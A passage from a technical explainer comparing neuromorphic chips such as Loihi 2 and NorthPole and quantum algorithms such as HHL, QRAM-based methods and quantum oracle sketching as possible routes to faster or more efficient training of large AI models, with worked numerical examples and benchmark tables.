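| NorthPole (IBM) | Digital matrix multiplication without spikes | 256 cores, 224 megabytes of memory | Language models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights |

Loihi 2 is more flexible than a simple spiking chip. Its messages can carry numbers of up to 32 bits, and users can program how each neuron behaves. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system supports up to 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, the connections that store weights.

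SpiNNaker2 uses small general-purpose processors, so researchers can change the neuron model in software. BrainScaleS-2 builds each neuron as an analog circuit whose voltage represents the membrane potential. These circuits run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, which is useful for simulating slow processes such as learning. But the circuits vary from one to the next, like the devices in memory crossbars.

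NorthPole borrows the brain's layout instead. Each core has its own memory and a unit that multiplies matrices of 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. All the weights stay on the chip, so NorthPole never has to fetch them from separate memory chips. It is best understood as an unusual digital inference chip, and we can learn little about spiking networks from its results.

### Why spiking networks are hard to train

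Backpropagation needs a gradient for every weight, but in a spiking network the true gradient is almost always zero. If a neuron's potential is 0.90 and its threshold is 1, raising the potential to 0.91 still produces no spike, so nothing changes downstream. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

The standard remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network keeps its sharp threshold in the forward pass, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, use a similar method for units that output zero unless their input x exceeds a threshold Δ in size. For the backward pass, they set the slope to

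σ(20(|x| − Δ))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If the input is 0.1 below the threshold, the true slope is 0 but the surrogate is 0.12. A weakened error signal can therefore get through and adjust the weights that feed the silent unit.

Surrogate gradients work, but training with them takes a lot of memory and time. Each potential depends on the one before it, so the backward pass must go back through every time step, using values that the hardware has stored or must recompute. A network with a million neurons and 100 steps produces 100 million potentials per training example, compared with a million activations in a conventional network of the same size. The steps also have to run in order, which makes poor use of a GPU. The error signal fades on the way back. With λ at 0.8, a change in potential has only about 1% of its original effect 20 steps later. Pan and colleagues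 also report that training becomes less stable and that a fixed threshold can leave many neurons permanently silent or too active.

Local learning rules avoid the backward pass. The best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection if its input spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it if the input arrives just after. A chip can do this with few resources because the rule uses only the timing of two neurons. But neither neuron has information about whether the network's final answer was right. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* notes that such rules, used alone, have not matched the best results on large problems. Most neuromorphic designs leave training to an ordinary computer, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. The exceptions include small self-learning circuits like those described earlier.

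Training on GPUs loses most of the benefit of spikes. Richter and colleagues explain that GPU threads work in lockstep and that GPU memory is fastest when it delivers data in long, regular blocks. An NVIDIA GPU runs threads in groups of 32. If 90% of the activations were zero at random and each thread handled one of them, all 32 would be zero only about 3% of the time, so the GPU could rarely skip a group. Large batches also reduce the benefit. If one token doesn't need a weight, another almost certainly does, so the hardware still has to fetch nearly all the weights. Large batches would also reduce the savings of a neuromorphic chip used for training.

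Such a chip would also need to store weights more precisely. Loihi 2 normally stores them in 8 bits, which is too coarse for the small updates made during training. Engineers can combine several synapses into one more precise weight, but this uses more memory, which is already too scarce for large models.

### SpikingBrain and the hardware that trained it

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation produced SpikingBrain, a pair of spiking language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The team trained them on GPUs, after simplifying the neurons to suit those chips. The neurons have no leak, and their threshold adapts to their activity. Each one turns its value into a whole number of spikes in a single calculation. During training, a GPU handles this number as an ordinary integer. A neuromorphic chip could spread it out over time as separate spikes, but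 only during inference.

The team trained both models on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. It also started from Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model that was already fully trained, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. Pan and colleagues estimate that this took less than 2% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Because the training ran on GPUs, SpikingBrain provides no evidence that neuromorphic chips can support training at this scale, though it is good evidence that Chinese GPUs can.

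In its most striking result, the 7-billion-weight model started answering more than 100 times sooner than a conventional model when given 4 million tokens of text. The speedup comes mainly from simpler forms of attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and the spikes again contributed little. They may save energy in future, since about 69% of the possible spikes were absent, but only on a chip that can take advantage of this.

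*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with a newer model that has 5 billion weights. The researchers converted Qwen3-4B into this model, including a version that handles images, in under 7,000 hours of computing time on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In simulations of a neuromorphic chip, spikes cut power by 46.5% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. To speed up the model on real GPUs, however, the researchers used 8-bit floating-point numbers instead of spikes. They describe conventional spiking neurons as "poorly suited to large-scale training".

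### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues ran a small language model, with 370 million weights, on neuromorphic hardware. Each weight is positive, negative or zero, and all the nonzero weights in a matrix have the same size, so the chip can replace multiplication with addition and subtraction. The model uses a fixed-size memory instead of attention. Its activations are 16-bit numbers, so it isn't strictly a spiking network. The table gives each system's best result across text lengths, processing one text at a time.

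| System | Generating text | Reading a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 41.5 tokens a second, 405 millijoules each | 6,632 tokens a second, 3.7 millijoules each |
| Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA GPU, running a similar-sized transformer | 15.2 tokens a second, 719 millijoules each | 3,153 tokens a second, 6.8 millijoules each |
| NVIDIA H100 running the same model as Loihi 2 | 13.5 tokens a second, 9,800 millijoules each | 84,600 tokens a second, 0.9 millijoules each |

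Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used a little over half the energy per token. Its energy advantage over the H100 was much larger, but generating text for one user leaves most of an H100 idle. Prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, is a better guide to training. In prefill, the H100 was 13 times faster than Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The Jetson ran its models in 16-bit precision, and the Loihi 2 system left out the model's input and output layers. The model was also weak, averaging about 40% on six language tests, compared with 51% for a conventional Qwen model with 500 million weights. Abreu and colleagues think better training could close much of the gap.

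Size is another obstacle. Including its output layer, the model would need 31 chips, or one for every 12 million weights. At that density, all of Hala Point would hold about 14 billion weights, far fewer than its 128 billion synapses. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, would need about 46,000 chips.

Richter and colleagues expect large gains from making the same model quieter. They trained it further so that more of its activations fell to zero, which removed 76% of the MACs and lowered its average test score from 41.9% to 39.7%. They then estimated the speed-up on Loihi 2 as

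1 / (0.8 + 0.2c) × 1 / r

where c is the share of activations that chips still have to send to one another and r is the share of MACs that remain on the chips. For generating text, c is 0.67 and r is 0.20, which gives a speed-up of 5.4 and about 224 tokens a second. The formula assumes that computing time falls in proportion to the number of MACs. This is plausible for an event-driven chip, but the researchers did not run the quieter model on one. For reading a prompt, they project 1.1 millijoules per token, which is still slightly more than the H100 needed in its best test.

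### Language models on NorthPole

NorthPole has run larger models and performed better against GPUs. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3-billion-weight model divided among 16 cards. Each of the 14 main layers had its own card, and the output layer took two. The system generated 28,356 tokens a second while the cards drew 672 watts. The researchers compared it with several GPUs running the same model.

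| Processor | Texts at once | Time per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1 millisecond | 42.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 milliseconds | 0.6 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 milliseconds | 4.8 |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 46 milliseconds | 19.2 |

IBM's headline figure, that NorthPole is 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU, comes from a comparison in which the GPU served only one user. With 16 users, NorthPole is about 9 times as efficient as the H100 and 2.2 times as efficient as the L4. NorthPole also ran at lower precision, using 4 bits for most weights and activations. The GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations, because the researchers knew of no GPU software for 4-bit activations. The researchers assumed that each GPU drew the same power however many users it served, which may have made the GPUs look less efficient than they were. Even so, no GPU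 in the test came close to NorthPole's combination of speed and efficiency.

Appuswamy and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory bandwidth, and a comparison with NVIDIA's current GPU, Rubin, supports their explanation. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 288-card rack that draws 30 kilowatts. The rack's peak 4-bit arithmetic is only about as fast as that of three Rubin GPUs, but its memory bandwidth equals that of about 190. Generating text for a few users depends mostly on bandwidth, so NorthPole is very good at it.

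This design severely limits memory. The rack stores about 65 gigabytes, less than a quarter of what one Rubin GPU can hold. An 8-billion-weight model takes 84 cards, which draw 10 kilowatts including their servers. This setup can serve 28 users if each text has at most 2,048 tokens. Doubling the limit to 4,096 tokens halves the number of users, because the chips must also store the record of earlier text.

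Training would make the memory shortage much worse. It typically needs 16 bytes per weight, so even the 3-billion-weight model would take up 48 gigabytes, the memory of 214 cards, before counting stored activations. IBM designed NorthPole for inference and uses GPUs to prepare the models it runs. DeBole and colleagues took up to two weeks on eight H100s just to adapt the 8-billion-weight model to lower precision.

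### What NeuroBench measures

Neuromorphic results are hard to compare because research groups have chosen their own tasks and units. The units include synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, according to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026), which also argues that these chips escape legal thresholds based on FLOP. NeuroBench is an attempt by a large group of universities and companies to agree on common tests.

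It has two tracks. The algorithm track tests a network without regard to the hardware, so researchers can simulate a spiking network on a GPU. Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroBench*, chose four kinds of task for it: learning new categories from a few examples, computer vision, decoding movement from brain signals and predicting chaotic systems. Besides accuracy, the track measures:

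- the memory needed for the model
- the share of weights that are zero
- the share of activations that are zero
- the number of operations per run of the model
- how many times a second the model has to run

NeuroBench reports how many operations a network takes on hardware that can't skip zeros, and how many of those operations have any effect. If 100 inputs each connect to 10 neurons, the first count is 1,000. If only 20 of those inputs spike and a tenth of their weights are zero, the second count is 180. NeuroBench also separates additions from multiply-accumulates (MACs). Together, these figures show how much a network would gain from event-driven hardware.

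These counts leave out the energy used to move data and update membrane potentials, which can determine whether using spikes saves any energy. The system track addresses this by measuring the speed and energy use of complete systems on tasks including ordinary machine learning and optimisation. Neither track shows whether a chip could train a large language model, but the system track should make claims about small devices easier to check.

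### Uses that suit neuromorphic chips

Event-driven chips suit devices that must always be on but rarely have anything to do. A sensor that listens for a particular sound may wait for hours, and a spiking chip uses very little energy during that time, which is valuable when the battery is small. Kashif and colleagues mention implanted or portable monitors that watch for abnormal heart or brain signals. These devices also need only small models, so the chips' limited memory matters less.

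Neuromorphic chips work well with event cameras. An ordinary camera sends complete images at fixed intervals, even if nothing has moved. Each pixel of an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so the camera's output already resembles spikes. A spiking processor can respond to one changed pixel without waiting for the next image. For a robot or drone, this can shorten the delay between seeing an obstacle and steering away from it.

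Robots and vehicles also have to combine data from several sensors. TechTarget cites a study in which Loihi 2 did this using a hundredth as much energy as an ordinary processor and a thirtieth as much as a GPU. In another test, a neuromorphic chip used 99.5% less energy than a GPU to classify images. However, the GPU was a GTX 1080 from 2016, and the models were simple. A modern low-power chip would be a tougher and more relevant comparison, since a small sensor wouldn't use a data-centre GPU.

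Neuromorphic chips may also be useful for running small language models. On a 500-token prompt, the model on Loihi 2 produced its first token after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for a similar-sized model on the Jetson. A voice assistant in a phone or car would benefit from this speed, and because it serves one person at a time, it would not need the large batches that make GPUs efficient.

The market for neuromorphic chips is still small. Each type of chip has its own programming tools, and none is as mature as PyTorch. TechTarget finds no compelling example of a high-volume product in which neuromorphic computing beats the alternatives. There is some commercial interest in specialised areas such as space, where power is scarce. Frontgrade Gaisler, which makes processors for spacecraft, is building neuromorphic technology from the company BrainChip into its AI chips.

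## Could a quantum computer speed up training?

Optical and neuromorphic chips are designed to make each operation faster or more energy-efficient. A quantum computer would instead need far fewer operations for some problems, although each one takes much longer than on a GPU. The reduction is enormous for factoring large numbers, but the known algorithms for training neural networks offer much less benefit. They require data in a form that is hard to supply, allow only a little of the result to be read out, or save too few steps to make up for the slow hardware.

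### Qubits and measurement

A qubit is a physical system with two basic states, such as two energy levels of an atom, labeled 0 and 1. It can also be in a superposition, a combination in which each state has a number called an amplitude. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with a probability equal to the square of that state's amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. Measurement ends the superposition, so learning more about the amplitudes requires preparing the qubit again.

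Three qubits have eight amplitudes, one for each pattern from 000 to 111, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. These amplitudes can't be used as memory cells, because nobody can read them all back. Measuring 300 qubits gives only 300 bits. A theorem called Holevo's bound shows that no encoding can store more than n classical bits in n qubits, as Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) is counting amplitudes when it says that 300 qubits could in theory store more information than there are particles in the known universe.

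The amplitudes are useful because they can interfere. An amplitude can be negative, so two contributions to the same outcome can cancel. One standard operation turns a qubit in state 0 into an equal superposition, with two amplitudes of about 0.71. Applying it again gives 0 with certainty, because the contributions to state 1, +0.5 and −0.5, cancel. A quantum algorithm arranges such cancellations so that wrong answers become unlikely. The interference has to be just right, so only some tasks benefit, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Move Fast, Quantum Maze Solvers Must Forget the Past* (2023).

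### Solving equations with HHL

Many proposals for quantum machine learning rely on HHL, an algorithm named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd. It solves Ax = b, where A is a known n×n matrix, b is a known list of n numbers and x is the unknown list. Linear regression, for example, reduces to this problem. HHL works in five steps:

1. It loads b as the amplitudes of about log₂ n qubits. A million numbers need only 20.
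2. It splits b into directions that A only stretches or shrinks, and records each stretch factor, λ, in extra qubits.
3. It multiplies the amplitude of each part by a number proportional to 1/λ, which undoes the stretching. This succeeds only some of the time, so the computer may have to repeat it.
4. It erases the record of the stretch factors, which leaves qubits with amplitudes proportional to x.
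5. It measures some property of x.

Suppose A leaves the first number in a list alone and halves the second, and b is (0.6, 0.8). Then x is (0.6, 1.6). The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so the computer holds x scaled to (0.35, 0.94). A direct measurement would give the second position 88% of the time, but it would not give the number 1.6.

Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, compare the running time with that of a standard classical method. Leaving out some smaller factors, they are

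quantum: log(n) × κ × s

classical: n × κ × s

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and κ is its condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest. Replacing n with log(n) is the promised exponential gain. For a trillion unknowns, it replaces a factor of 10¹² with about 40.

This gain depends on the matrix. If most entries are nonzero, as in the weight matrices of most neural networks, s is close to n and the quantum time is no longer logarithmic. An ill-conditioned matrix causes the same problem because it shrinks vectors in some directions almost to zero, and the algorithm must measure those tiny stretch factors very accurately before it can undo them. In the small example κ is 2, but if κ grows as fast as n, so does the running time.

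Reading the answer is another obstacle, because recovering all n numbers in x takes a number of runs at least roughly proportional to n, which cancels the gain. The 550 billion weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra would fit into the amplitudes of 40 qubits, but each measurement would yield at most 40 bits. Even at 4 bits per weight, reading them all would take at least 55 billion runs.

HHL is therefore best for questions with short answers. One proposed algorithm uses it to calculate what a very wide neural network would predict after training, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this algorithm doesn't produce weights that a classical computer could use, so they don't count it as a training method.

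### Loading data into superposition

HHL's logarithmic running time assumes that the data is available in superposition. Entering a trillion stored numbers one at a time would take a trillion steps, which would cancel the speedup. Most proposals avoid this by assuming quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which can look up many addresses at once. If addresses 1 and 2 hold the numbers 7 and 5, QRAM turns a superposition of the two addresses into a superposition of "address 1, number 7" and "address 2, number 5", with the same amplitudes.

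The best-known design, bucket-brigade QRAM, sends each request through a tree of quantum switches. Each request activates only a few switches, a number that grows roughly with the logarithm of the memory's size, but the tree needs about as many switches as there are stored items. Correcting errors in all of them would take time proportional to the memory's size.

Running the memory without error correction may be feasible for HHL, which tolerates fairly high error rates, but it is much harder for algorithms that query the memory many times. Grover's algorithm, which searches N items in about √N steps, would need an error rate below one in a million to search a trillion items, while current quantum operations fail 0.1% to 1% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these limits could restrict some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) items, compared with the 20 trillion tokens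 used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a QRAM needs so many classical processors to control it that those processors could often solve the problem themselves.

### Dequantization

Even a perfect QRAM would not guarantee an exponential speedup, because a classical computer with similar access to the data can sometimes do almost as well. Ewin Tang showed this in 2019 for a quantum algorithm that recommends products to customers. Finding such a classical replacement is called dequantization.

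The idea is to imitate what a quantum computer gets by loading a list and measuring it, which is a random position chosen with probability proportional to the square of its entry. A suitable classical data structure can supply the same samples. To estimate the sum of products of two long lists, x and y, a program picks positions j in this way and averages

(sum of the squares in x) × yⱼ / xⱼ

For x = (3, 4) and y = (2, 1), the squares of the entries in x sum to 25. The program picks the first position 36% of the time and gets 16.67, and otherwise gets 6.25. Weighted by how often each occurs, these results average to 10, the correct answer. The number of samples depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the lists, so the program may not need to read most of the data.

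Such methods work well for low-rank matrices, whose rows are mixtures of a few patterns. A typical example is a matrix of customers' tastes in films. For a broad class of these problems, the quantum advantage shrinks from exponential to polynomial, as Kerenidis (2026) explains in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*. A polynomial advantage can still be large. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) puts the difference at a fourth power, so a classical algorithm could take up to 10¹² steps where a quantum one takes 1,000.

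Kerenidis also notes that dequantized algorithms seem slower in practice than ordinary programs that use the full matrix. Quantum linear algebra might therefore still beat the programs people actually run, but showing this would take large, fast, error-corrected machines and an efficient QRAM. HHL also keeps its advantage for sparse, well-conditioned, high-rank matrices if the loading and readout problems can be solved.

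### The need for structure

A theorem from November 2026 clarifies when an exponential gain is possible. The gain is measured in queries, where each query is one reading of the input by the algorithm. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query can interact with many at once but doesn't reveal everything in them.

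Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a result about polynomials that would limit what quantum queries can achieve on random inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence has now proved it, using an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude, and a computer has checked the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how it lets a classical computer imitate a quantum one:

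1. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree d of at most 2T.
2. Unless this polynomial is nearly constant, some input bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, meaning that flipping it tends to change the result noticeably.
3. The classical computer reads that bit, inserts its value and looks for the next influential bit.
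4. When no influential bits remain, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer knows roughly how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer "yes".

This works for most random inputs, and the number of bits read grows only as a fixed power of T. An exponential saving in queries for yes-or-no questions therefore requires structured inputs. Shor's factoring algorithm has such inputs, because it looks for the period of a repeating function. When an algorithm must handle every possible input, with no promise of structure, Microsoft (2020) had already reported that the largest possible gain is a fourth power.

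Aaronson stresses that the new theorem doesn't affect factoring or the simulation of chemistry. It also doesn't cover search problems, some of which allow exponential speedups even on random inputs, and it applies to the number of times an algorithm reads the data, not to total computing time. Training data isn't random, so the theorem doesn't rule out a quantum method for training. Researchers would still need to find a pattern in the problem that interference can exploit, and the grammar and recurring themes of language don't guarantee that one exists.

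### Logical qubits in 2026

All of these algorithms need long calculations, but physical qubits make errors too often to complete them. Error correction spreads one logical qubit over several physical qubits. Repeated checks compare the physical qubits with one another to help locate errors without measuring the stored state. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, often around 1%, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

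Error correction can require thousands of physical qubits for each logical one. For the surface code, the leading method for superconducting circuits, the formula used by Gundlach and colleagues gives about 4,000, with a physical error rate of 0.1% and a target of one error in 10¹⁸ operations.

Progress has been fast in the past year. In November 2025, Harvard physicists demonstrated error correction below the threshold with 448 atoms, using a design they describe as scalable in principle. In July, IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, which are a more demanding type of operation. Logical error rates were a tenth of the physical ones. The machine took about 15 minutes to finish the task, a sampling problem designed to be hard for classical computers.

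The most reliable logical qubits come from Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 charged barium atoms as physical qubits. In October 2026 its logical memory made about five errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Each logical qubit took up to 37 physical ones, so Helios had room for only two. Quantinuum (2026) reports that a different code, used a month earlier, needed 10 physical qubits per logical qubit but had ten times the error rate.

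The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell twelvefold when a logical qubit grew from 7 to 19 physical qubits, and twelvefold again when it grew to 37. Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. The arithmetic is plausible, since if the pattern continued for six more steps, each logical qubit would need 271 physical ones and have an error rate of about 1.7 in a trillion. But storing a state is easier than computing with it. In a simple operation between two logical qubits, Helios made about one error in every 14,000 uses.

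Speed has improved less than reliability. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a superconducting machine with a 2-megahertz clock would perform about 10,000 logical operations a second, because error correction slows it about a hundredfold. Trapped ions, the technology in Helios, are usually more accurate but much slower. One commercial ion machine takes half a millisecond for a physical two-qubit operation, about a thousand times as long as a superconducting machine takes.

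### When fewer steps are worth it

A quadratic speedup, such as Grover's, replaces N steps with √N. Suppose a GPU does 10¹⁵ operations a second and a quantum computer does 10⁴ logical ones. They take equally long when

N / 10¹⁵ = √N / 10⁴

so √N is 10¹¹ and N is 10²². That much work would take one GPU 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and only longer calculations would favour the quantum computer. It would also have to perform 10¹¹ operations with almost no errors, whereas the logical operations on Helios fail every 14,000 or so.

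Developers train large models on many GPUs at once. For a quantum computer to match 100,000 GPUs working in parallel, √N must reach 10¹⁶, so the break-even point is 10³² operations, reached after about 30,000 years. Adding quantum computers also helps less than adding GPUs. If 100 quantum computers each searched a hundredth of a list, they would finish in a tenth of the time one would need, while 100 GPUs would finish in a hundredth.

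The table gives the break-even time for other speedups, ignoring the cost of loading data and any extra constant factors.

| Quantum steps needed for N classical steps | Against one GPU | Against 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| N^(2/3) | 30 billion years | 3 × 10²⁰ years |
| N^(1/2), a quadratic speedup | 116 days | 30,000 years |
| N^(1/3) | 32 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| N^(1/4), a quartic speedup | 0.5 seconds | 21 seconds |

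A quartic speedup would clearly be useful if it applied to training, but a quadratic one would not be. The example run described earlier takes 50,000 GPUs 14 days to perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if a quantum algorithm sped up the entire run quadratically, its 7.7 × 10¹² steps would take about 25 years.

### A forecast for deep learning

Gundlach and colleagues looked for quantum algorithms that could help at each stage of deep learning, from choosing the data to training the network. They compared quantum computers and GPUs by how many operations one dollar buys in one second. For a superconducting quantum computer, they estimated 10⁵ logical operations, including some parallel work on different qubits. A dollar rents enough H100 GPUs to do about 10¹⁸ operations in the same time. The quantum computer is therefore about 10¹³ times slower for the same money, so an algorithm with a quadratic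 speedup would break even on a problem that takes 10²⁶ classical operations.

They also projected how hardware might improve, and allowed a quantum computer at most a month to finish a task. One possible task was searching for good hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of each weight update. Grover's algorithm would be worth using only for a search of about 10²⁴ combinations. The largest hyperparameter search they knew of involved several hundred experiments.

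Matrix multiplication, the main work of training, offers a smaller gain. An ordinary program needs about n³ steps to multiply two n×n matrices, and a quantum algorithm needs about n²/ε, where ε is the permitted error. For matrices 10,000 wide, the quantum computer saves at most a factor of 10,000, and less as the permitted error shrinks. A slowdown of 10¹³ is far larger than that saving. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the assumptions in their model, quantum matrix multiplication almost always remained uncompetitive until after 2050.

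Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent for classical matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This settles how far classical algorithms could close the gap. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have left quantum computers almost no room for improvement. At a width of 10,000, n^(9/4) is only ten times n², though GPUs use simpler methods because the theoretically fastest ones have too much overhead.

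The quantum algorithm for attention has the same weakness. It assumes that each token attends to only k others. For a text of a million tokens with k = 100, it would need roughly a hundredth as many steps as ordinary attention.

The most promising case was selecting training data. Developers often group similar documents to remove duplicates and choose useful examples. A quantum clustering method could group them in time that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but it needs QRAM and data that falls into clear groups. GPUs would still have to do the training itself.

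Some of the estimates are rough. The quantum price is for a 27-qubit machine, and a large error-corrected one could cost a very different amount. But the model favours quantum computers in several ways. It counts one logical gate as equal to one floating-point operation, although multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many gates. It also assumes that the quantum algorithms have no extra constant factors.

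Better circuit design could make that last assumption more realistic. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes how an AI model reduced a combined measure of the qubits and gates needed for seven of eight common building blocks. The reductions ranged from 4.1-fold to more than 9,100-fold, though nobody had run the circuits on quantum hardware. For matrix multiplication, faster gates would matter more than extra qubits. Photonic quantum computers, which use particles of light as qubits, might have faster gates, but Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to judge.

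### Saving memory with oracle sketching

Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google and the quantum company Oratomic make the best case for quantum machine learning. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM and saves memory instead of time. It reads each data sample once, uses it to adjust the quantum state slightly and discards it.

Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1, and a quantum computer receives a stream of a million random samples from it. Each time the computer receives an entry with the value 1, it rotates the phase of that entry's amplitude by 0.18 degrees. Each entry appears about 1,000 times, so the rotations add up to roughly 180 degrees, which turns a positive amplitude into a negative one. Entries with the value 0 don't change. The computer has then applied the whole table to a superposition, as a QRAM query would, without storing the table.

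Random differences in how often entries appear cause errors, but these shrink in proportion to N/M, where N is the number of entries and M the number of samples. With less carefully designed rotations the error would be about N²/M, and the method would need so many samples that the advantage would disappear. Each query also needs its own batch of samples, as *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) notes. An algorithm with Q queries and a total permitted error of ε therefore needs about

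NQ²/ε

samples. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate.

They apply the method to linear equations, classification and dimension reduction. In classification, the computer learns from items with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. It finds the weights w that minimise

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X holds the items' features, y holds their labels and λ penalises large weights. This is a form of training, though for a model with a single layer. The quantum computer turns its result into a small classical model by measuring many copies of the final state. The small model can then predict the labels of new items, which avoids reading out every weight.

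For data with D features, the number of qubits needed grows only as a power of log D. Zhao and colleagues prove that a classical computer with only about D^0.99 memory, reading the same kind of stream, cannot match this, however long it computes. If the data also keeps changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical computer with too little memory needs vastly more samples. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, these proofs don't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

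They assume that each item has few nonzero features, that the equations are well-conditioned, and that new items don't lie too close to the boundary between the two labels. Dimension reduction also needs a rough initial guess and one pattern that clearly stands out. The proofs that classical computers fail use specially constructed datasets, so they don't show that every real dataset is hard.

Zhao and colleagues used classical simulations to estimate how much memory the method would need on two kinds of real data, film reviews and measurements of gene activity in cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits would do the same job as classical methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. They predicted the quantum results from the method's guarantees, without simulating the full circuits. The classical methods needed little memory by GPU standards. They stored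 at most about 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each, and one Rubin GPU can hold 1,200 times as much.

The saving would matter for datasets too large for classical memory, but loading that much data is a serious problem. A data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs has enough fast memory for about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ numbers. At 10⁴ logical operations a second, a quantum computer would take about 9,000 years to read that many samples once, even if each took only one operation. Zhao and colleagues accept that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. They hope to process many samples in parallel, which the method's simple rotations should make easier. But *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that slow loading may remain a barrier.

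Some problems need far more data. *The Quartic Gap* describes a specially constructed set of N equations that a quantum computer can solve with about log N qubits, but only after reading roughly N³ log² N samples. For 1,000 equations, that is around 10¹¹ samples, which would take almost four months to read at the same speed. An ordinary computer can store and solve 1,000 equations in well under a second.

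Other researchers are building on the method. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) uses it to estimate properties of graphs, and *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) examines how long the qubits must stay stable while data arrives. Kerenidis considers oracle sketching a quantum counterpart to traditional machine learning rather than to deep learning, for which researchers are developing trainable quantum circuits. The method seems best suited to scientific instruments, such as sky-survey telescopes, that produce more data than anyone can store. Developers of language models already store their training text and can reread it as often as they need.

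## What have quantum computers done for machine learning so far?

The algorithms in the previous section need large, error-corrected machines. Today's smaller machines can run circuits with adjustable settings, which learn from data much as a neural network does. Researchers have used such circuits to analyse medical data, adjust a language model and generate samples from complicated probability distributions. Careful comparisons on ordinary data have found no advantage over classical models. The more convincing results come from inherently quantum problems.

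### A circuit that learns

*Divide et Impera quantum neural networks for modular hybrid computing architectures* (Casciaro, Mascherpa and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in a simple quantum neural network. The input data sets some of the gates, trainable parameters set others, and measurements give the output.

Suppose a single qubit starts in state 0. An input of 0.5 rotates it by 0.5 radians, and a trainable gate with the angle θ = 0.7 rotates it further. A measurement then gives 0 in 68% of runs. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the average result is

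cos(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.36

This average is the network's output, and training adjusts θ to bring it closer to the correct answer. Each run gives only +1 or −1, so estimating the average to within about 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 runs.

Larger circuits link many qubits with gates. Gates act linearly on the amplitudes, so they can't supply the nonlinear functions that an ordinary neural network applies between layers. Many designs therefore feed in the same data again between layers, which lets the output depend on the data in more complicated ways. Casciaro and colleagues warn that many repetitions make the circuit harder to train.

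### The cost of a gradient

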